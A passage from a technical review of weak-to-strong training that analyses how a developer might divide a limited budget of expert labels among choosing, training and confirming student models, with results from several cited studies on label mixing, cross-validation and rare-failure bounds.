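This was an extreme case, but in more than half of the 24 transfers, the method that did best on the original dataset was not the best on the new one. Choosing by accuracy on the original dataset would have lost just under 2 points of accuracy on average, and about 10 points or more in two cases. Most of the large losses involved SEAM, whose results varied widely between datasets. Among the other three methods, the one that did best on the original dataset was never more than 2.6 points behind the best on the new one. Some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance, since the test sets had only about 900 to 2,300 items.

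Le and colleagues also varied settings within a method, which is closer to the choice a developer usually faces. In one experiment, they tried three strengths of a penalty that keeps the student's weights near their pretrained values. The strength that did best on HelpSteer3 also did best on UltraFeedback, but it did worst on Anthropic Helpful, 2 points behind the best. It led by only 0.4 points on HelpSteer3, so that result may be due to chance. Stopping early based on validation results from the original dataset improved the Llama student on all three datasets but lowered the Qwen student's accuracy on all three, by about 3 points on Anthropic Helpful.

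Some choices did carry over. The researchers picked ANCHOR's strength using Llama and HelpSteer3, and that value was the best or tied for best of three in all nine comparisons, including those with Qwen and a different training dataset.

Besides difficulty, these datasets differ in their kinds of prompts and answers and in the standards that people or models used to judge the answers, so a change in ranking may partly reflect a change in what counts as a good answer. Strong models trained on correct labels from the original dataset were, on average, 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on correct labels from the new one, so weak labels were not the main reason for the lower accuracy on new data.

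Jeon and colleagues studied a different shift, in which the supervisor learns from one kind of data and then labels another kind for the student. In one experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labeled corrupted images. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

Their results are mixed on whether a shift changes how methods rank. Of four methods that use a single supervisor, bootstrapping was the worst on ordinary ImageNet photographs but the best on each of three shifted image datasets. Those datasets contain different tasks, including identifying animals and detecting tumors, so the shift may not have caused the change in ranking. On Amazon reviews, where the task stayed the same, plain fine-tuning and bootstrapping were the top two of the four both with and without the shift, for each of two pairs of models.

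Before using a student on items that experts can't check, a developer can see whether A's lead over B shrinks as the labeled items get harder. If it does, the lead may reverse on items harder still. With a few hundred labels the trend will be noisy, but even a rough downward trend should make the developer hesitate to choose A because of a 2-point lead on easy items alone.

### Rare failures

Even a representative set of perfect labels says little about failures that happen less than once in a few hundred items. If a student fails on a share $p$ of items, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, after a clean test:

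$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 labels and no failures, the upper limit on the student's failure rate is just under 1%. A student that fails at that rate would fail almost 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, again with no failures.

Two students with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how harmful their mistakes are. Suppose A and B are both 80% accurate. All of A's mistakes are harmless, but B gives dangerous advice on 0.5% of items. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can't distinguish them. Even if the developer records dangerous answers separately, there is a 22% chance that B will give none on 300 items. It takes about 600 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

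The winner's curse applies here too. If 20 students each fail on 1% of items, any one of them has about a 5% chance of showing no failures on 300 labels. But if they fail on unrelated items, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will show no failures and wrongly look safer than the others. If a student is chosen from 20 because it had no failures, the limit should be about $6/n$, or 2% with 300 labels. With a confirmation set, the limit is $3/n$ again.

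Expert mistakes also weaken the limit. If experts overlook a third of the dangerous answers, finding none in 300 items only rules out failure rates above about 1.5%.

Developers can learn more from the same number of labels if they know where failures are likely. Suppose they can identify the 5% of items on which dangerous advice is most likely, such as questions about medicines. If a student has no failures on 300 random items from that group, its failure rate there is probably below 1%. Failures in the group would then probably affect less than 0.05% of all items. The test doesn't measure failures in the other 95%.

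## How should a fixed budget of expert labels be spent?

A developer who uses 300 trusted labels to choose between students could have trained a student on them instead. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) raised this objection to research on few-shot learning, where a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Earlier researchers had trained on very few examples but tuned their methods on much larger validation sets. Perez and colleagues argued that a fair comparison has to count the validation labels too, because a rival method could have trained on them.

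The objection applies equally to weak-to-strong training. Using expert labels for selection is wasteful if they would improve the student more as training data.

### Training on the trusted labels

Zhu and colleagues compared the two uses on the eight datasets where selection sets larger than about 30 labels per class had added little benefit. For selection, they trained COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods in their tests, on the weak labels and used the trusted labels to choose its hyperparameters and stopping point. For training, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the trusted labels alone.

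COSINE did better than direct fine-tuning with fewer than five trusted labels per class, but fine-tuning had usually overtaken it by about 10 per class. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks with 10 labels per class, or 20 labels in total for a yes/no task. On two tasks that involve classifying how things named in a sentence are related, fine-tuning caught up at 10 to 20 labels per class.

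There were exceptions. On AGNews, a news-sorting task, COSINE was still about 1 point ahead of LoRA with 20 labels per class, although fine-tuning with adapters (small extra layers) had overtaken COSINE. Of the two name-finding datasets, CoNLL-03 took only 50 sentences, but OntoNotes, which has 18 kinds of name, took about 400. That is still only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences COSINE trained on.

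These results don't mean that a developer should throw the weak labels away. Zhu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of label.

1. In the weak stage, they trained the student on the weak labels, using the trusted labels to choose the hyperparameters and stopping point.
2. In the expert stage, they continued training the same student on the trusted labels for a fixed 6,000 steps.

The expert stage usually helped, even with five labels per class. It also removed most of the differences between methods. Students that started with plain fine-tuning on weak labels did as well as or better than those that started with COSINE or another elaborate method. With 50 trusted labels per class, the weak labels added little. On six of the eight datasets, using both kinds of label was less than 1% better than fine-tuning on trusted labels alone. Mixing them in one training set usually worked less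 well than using them in sequence.

The expert stage worked best when about half of the trusted labels contradicted the weak ones, and much less well when more than 70% agreed with them. A trusted label that repeats the weak label can't correct an error. If the weak supervisor is right on 80% of items, about 80% of the trusted labels in a random sample will agree with it, so random items may be a poor choice. Before buying labels, a developer can't know which ones will contradict the supervisor, but items on which the student and supervisor disagree are a reasonable guess.

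Training on trusted labels also involves choosing a learning rate and other settings, which is one argument for using the labels for selection instead. Zhu and colleagues used no labels to choose these settings. They picked them at random from published ranges, kept them the same for every dataset and used the model from the last training step. Better settings might have made direct fine-tuning look even stronger. But the published ranges probably came from other people's tuning on plentiful labels, and a developer with an unusual task may not have such a range.

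A fine-tuned language model may also supply weak labels that are more worth keeping than those from the keyword rules in these experiments.

### How much to spend on weak labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assigned prices to weak and expert labels in the standard weak-to-strong experiment and varied how much of the budget went to each. Qwen1.5 0.5B was the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B was the student. The student trained first on weak labels and then on a separate set of expert labels.

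They found that the best division depends on the budget's size. If the budget is too small to buy many expert labels, all of it should be spent on weak labels. A medium budget should be split between the two, because the student benefits from some expert labels after it has learned most of what it can from weak ones. If the developer can afford enough expert labels to train the student fully, weak labels are not worth buying.

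The table gives the best results, assuming a weak label costs a tenth as much as an expert label. Each accuracy is an average over three yes/no tasks.

| Budget (price of this many expert labels) | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in each prompt | Weak share of labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
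| 4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mixture is roughly 135 expert labels and 1,200 weak ones. At 1,025, it is roughly 980 expert labels and 420 weak ones. If weak labels cost half as much as expert labels, they are much worse value, and the best students at a budget of 1,025 trained on expert labels alone.

Most of these accuracies varied by 1 to 3 points between random seeds. Each is also the highest test accuracy among several mixtures, so it is slightly inflated by chance, and a developer would not know in advance which mixture was best.

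Mallen and Belrose counted the validation labels used for early stopping as part of the budget, which makes their comparison fairer than most. They did not count the ground-truth labels used to tune the learning rates on Amazon polarity and BoolQ. Neither dataset is among the three tasks in the table, so the learning rates were in effect defaults for those tasks.

They also tried collecting expert labels for the items on which the student was least confident after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 and made no difference at larger budgets. The 2-point gain is within the variation between seeds.

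Larger students seem to need fewer expert labels. On a yes/no version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, training on 256 or 1,024 expert labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability but was less reliable for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten expert labels, although details of OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have helped. If this pattern holds for current models, which are far more capable, the budget at which weak labels stop being worth buying has fallen since 2024.

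### Newer evidence on mixing labels

Weak labels have also become much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a 2026 paper on detecting hate speech in TikTok posts, reports that 25,000 labels from a language model cost 29 dollars and 530 human labels cost 44 dollars, which makes a human label about 70 times as expensive. Three of four small text classifiers performed better when trained on the 25,000 model labels than on the full set of human labels, which cost 316 dollars.

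The language model was probably more capable than the classifiers that learned from it, so this was not weak-to-strong training. Classifiers trained on the model's labels made 11–30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. A system that sends only low-confidence answers to people would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain probabilistic assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an irreducible error. This result is consistent with Mallen and Belrose's finding that adding weak labels eventually stops helping, but it doesn't show that expert labels would remove the error.

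Experts can also improve the weak labels before training. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) directs experts to items on which several language models disagree, then uses their feedback to revise the models' written labeling rules. The revised rules worked better than rules that experts had developed by hand. If a weak supervisor follows written instructions, clarifying one misunderstood rule may fix thousands of labels.

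A developer may not have to find the exact best split. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, divided budgets between example answers for fine-tuning and data for reinforcement learning. For most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits gave results within 10% of the best. Splits that worked for small models usually worked for larger ones too. But a student within 10% of the best could have 72% accuracy instead of 80%, which is a large loss when choosing between configurations. The analysis also leaves out budgets below 5,000 labels, where the results were noisy.

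### Using a label twice

A developer can sometimes use the same trusted labels for both selection and training. Zhu and colleagues used theirs to choose the student in the weak stage and then to train it in the expert stage. This works because the developer chooses the student before it trains on those labels. After that training, the developer can't use them to choose settings for the expert stage or to check whether that stage helped.

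Cross-validation gets around this problem by training several students on different parts of the data. With 300 trusted labels, it could work as follows.

1. Divide the labels into five groups of 60.
2. Train each configuration on the weak labels and then on four of the groups, and score it on the remaining group.
3. Repeat until every group has served once as the test.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest average score.
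5. Train that configuration again on all 300 labels. This last step is called refitting.

Each label then helps to score every configuration and to train the final student. For 20 configurations, the procedure takes 100 runs of the expert stage, plus a final one. The weak stage doesn't use the trusted labels, so it runs only once per configuration. *FewNLU* (2021), a benchmark for few-shot learning, uses a similar procedure that averages each setting's results over several splits of one small labeled set.

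Cross-validation can't make up for having very few labels. Perez and colleagues used it to choose between 16 settings of a few-shot method, ADAPET, with 32 labeled examples for each of eight language tasks. The chosen settings averaged 73.0, compared with 73.9 for a random choice and 77.2 for the best settings. Scores varied by about 2 points between sets of 32 examples, so cross-validation may be no worse than a random choice, but it clearly missed most of the possible gain.

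The gap between the best and average settings suggests a spread of about 2 points. With 32 separate selection labels and 18% disagreement, the Gaussian model predicts a gain of about 1 point over a random pick. Cross-validation may have done worse because it trains a new model for each group, and models trained on so few examples can vary a lot.

Perez and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose prompts, and found no clear improvement as the number of examples rose from 5 to 40. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings for ADAPET would take several thousand examples. This is far more than the 100 labels that worked well for Lang and colleagues, perhaps because their student models also learned from large sets of weak labels and so varied less.

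Refitting on all the data can make a model worse. Ram, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation*, compared models before and after refitting in 400 tuning problems, using a method based on decision trees. Refitting helped in 65% of cases, hurt in 22% and made no significant difference in the rest. The datasets had at least 1,000 rows, so the results may not carry over to a few hundred labels.

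Ram and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to refit, based on how much refitting reduces the error on all the labeled data. For 20 configurations, 500 labels and 95% confidence, the rule requires a reduction of about 33 percentage points. A student that is 80% accurate can improve by at most 20 points, so it could never meet this threshold. With so few labels, the developer has to rely on the general tendency for refitting to help, then check the refitted student on a confirmation set.

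### Dividing 500 labels

Suppose the developer from the running example, with 20 configurations and a spread of 2 points, has a budget of 500 expert labels. Using 100 of them for selection gains about 2.1 points over a random pick, using 300 gains 2.8, and using all 500 gains 3.1.

Keeping 200 labels for confirmation therefore lowers the chosen student's true accuracy by about 0.3 points, but it gives the developer an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Without a confirmation set, the only estimate would be the chosen student's score on the 500 selection labels, which would be about 1.4 points too high on average.

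For a fixed list of 20 configurations, that biased score would be closer to the truth because it uses more labels. Its typical error is about 2.2 points. The confirmation set is most useful after a long or adaptive search, when the bias can be much larger.

The developer could also move some of the 300 selection labels to training. The table shows how much the extra training labels would have to raise accuracy to make up for the less reliable selection. This calculation treats the total gain as the sum of the gains from selection and training.

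| Selection labels | Training labels | Confirmation labels | Gain from selection (points) | Gain needed from training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 200 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 2.8 |

Training on 100 of the labels only has to add 0.3 points to be worthwhile, and training on 200 has to add 0.8. Leaving no labels for selection is much harder to justify, because removing the last 100 selection labels loses 2.1 points.

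Mallen and Belrose's results give a rough idea of what training on expert labels might add when weak labels cost a hundredth as much. One version of their method reached 75% accuracy with weak labels alone. The best mixture with fewer than 250 expert labels reached 76%, and the best with fewer than 1,000 reached 82%. Training on 200 expert labels would therefore probably add enough to justify moving them from selection to training, but the 1-point gain with fewer than 250 is within the variation between seeds.

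A developer who follows Zhu and colleagues and uses the same 300 labels for selection and then for training doesn't need to divide them. However, the gains from selection and training probably won't add up in full. The expert stage removed most of the differences between Zhu and colleagues' methods, so it may also remove much of the benefit of choosing a good student in the weak stage. The developer would also need to fix the settings for the expert stage in advance, since no selection labels would be left to tune them.

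The developer could use the 200 confirmation labels to check whether the expert stage did serious damage, scoring the student before and after that stage and keeping the version with the higher score. If both versions are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of items, the higher score will overstate accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points on average. This bias is small enough to accept in order to avoid a failed training run.

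### What an expert label costs

The price of a label depends mostly on how long an expert takes to check an item. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automated attempts to explain what goes on inside AI models, describes one of its authors labeling 233 items in about eight hours, or roughly two minutes each. At that speed, 500 labels would take about 17 hours. At an illustrative rate of 100 dollars an hour, they would cost about 1,700 dollars. If each item took an hour to check, the same 500 labels would cost 50,000 dollars.

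The labeler for *DECODE* had help from Claude Opus 4.8, which suggested a label and gave reasons for it. Such help can save time, but it may lead experts to accept the model's mistakes, which favors any student that makes the same ones.

Wang and colleagues, citing earlier studies, put ordinary human annotation at 0.50 to 1 dollar per example. They estimate that training a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters costs at most 0.0003 dollars per example. At that rate, training 20 students on 10,000 weakly labeled items each would cost at most about 60 dollars, far less than 500 expert labels. But with a much larger student, the 20 training runs could easily cost more than the labels, and the developer would save more by training fewer students.

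### Fewer configurations and borrowed defaults

Shortening the list of configurations saves few labels by itself, but it can be worthwhile if the developer has good reasons to exclude some. With 100 selection labels, choosing from five configurations instead of 20 reduces the gain from 2.1 points to 1.3. The shorter list is therefore better if its configurations are, on average, at least 0.8 points more accurate than those on the full list.

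A developer can search for good configurations on other tasks that have plenty of correct answers, as Mallen and Belrose did for their learning rates. They can also tune on a smaller model. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which studies pretraining on a limited amount of Arabic text, recommends tuning hyperparameters on a small model and transferring them to a larger one with µP, a way of scaling networks so that good settings carry over. For models with at least 380 million parameters, adding text in a second language helped more than tuning hyperparameters. This may not hold for weak-to-strong fine-tuning, which is a different setting, but the developer should consider whether improving the data would help more than trying another learning rate.

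Perez and colleagues advise against borrowing settings that someone tuned on the same benchmark, because the labels used for that tuning go uncounted. This matters for a researcher who claims that a method needs few labels, but not for a developer with a new task. The developer should use any good default, while remembering that settings can rank differently on new data.

If the remaining configurations are all about equally good, choosing among them gains little. With a spread of half a point instead of 2 points, using 300 labels to choose among 20 configurations gains less than 0.3 points. In that case, the developer should train on most of the labels and keep the rest for confirmation.

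If too few labels are spent on selection, a good method can also go unused. *LAMP* (2026) introduces a way to adapt image models, with several settings to choose. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, selection with one validation image per class fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases. With the full validation set of 540 images per class, the same search improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

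### When to stop buying labels

A developer can calculate the most that accuracy could improve with more selection labels. Under the Gaussian model, the average regret for 20 configurations with 18% disagreement is at most 1.7 points with 100 labels, 1.0 with 300 and about 0.75 with 500, whatever the spread. A developer who has 300 labels and wouldn't pay for a 1-point improvement can stop buying selection labels. These limits apply to the average, so a developer who needs protection from an unlucky choice should use the stricter paired calculation.

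The developer can test whether more training labels would help by training on 50, 100 and 200 labels and checking whether accuracy is still rising. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) extends this idea to probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activations, by fitting curves that predict a probe's error from the number of labels and the size of the model. It compares the cost of reaching a target error by collecting more labels with the cost of reaching it by moving to a larger model. Each model has a minimum error that more labels can't reduce, so beyond some point only a better model helps.

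The predictions were best with a million labels and curves fitted to at least four models. A developer with a few hundred labels can't measure the curve nearly as well. If training on 200 labels instead of 100 adds 1 point, a selection set of 100 will often be too small to detect it. Only a steep rise or an obvious plateau would be a good reason to change the plan.

The number of confirmation labels needed depends on the decision they have to support. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used 50 answers from a single physician, which were enough to detect large effects but not small ones. For a student with 80% accuracy, 50 labels give a standard error of 5.7 points. This is precise enough to reject a student whose accuracy has fallen to 60%, but not to show that a student with 80% accuracy is above 75%.
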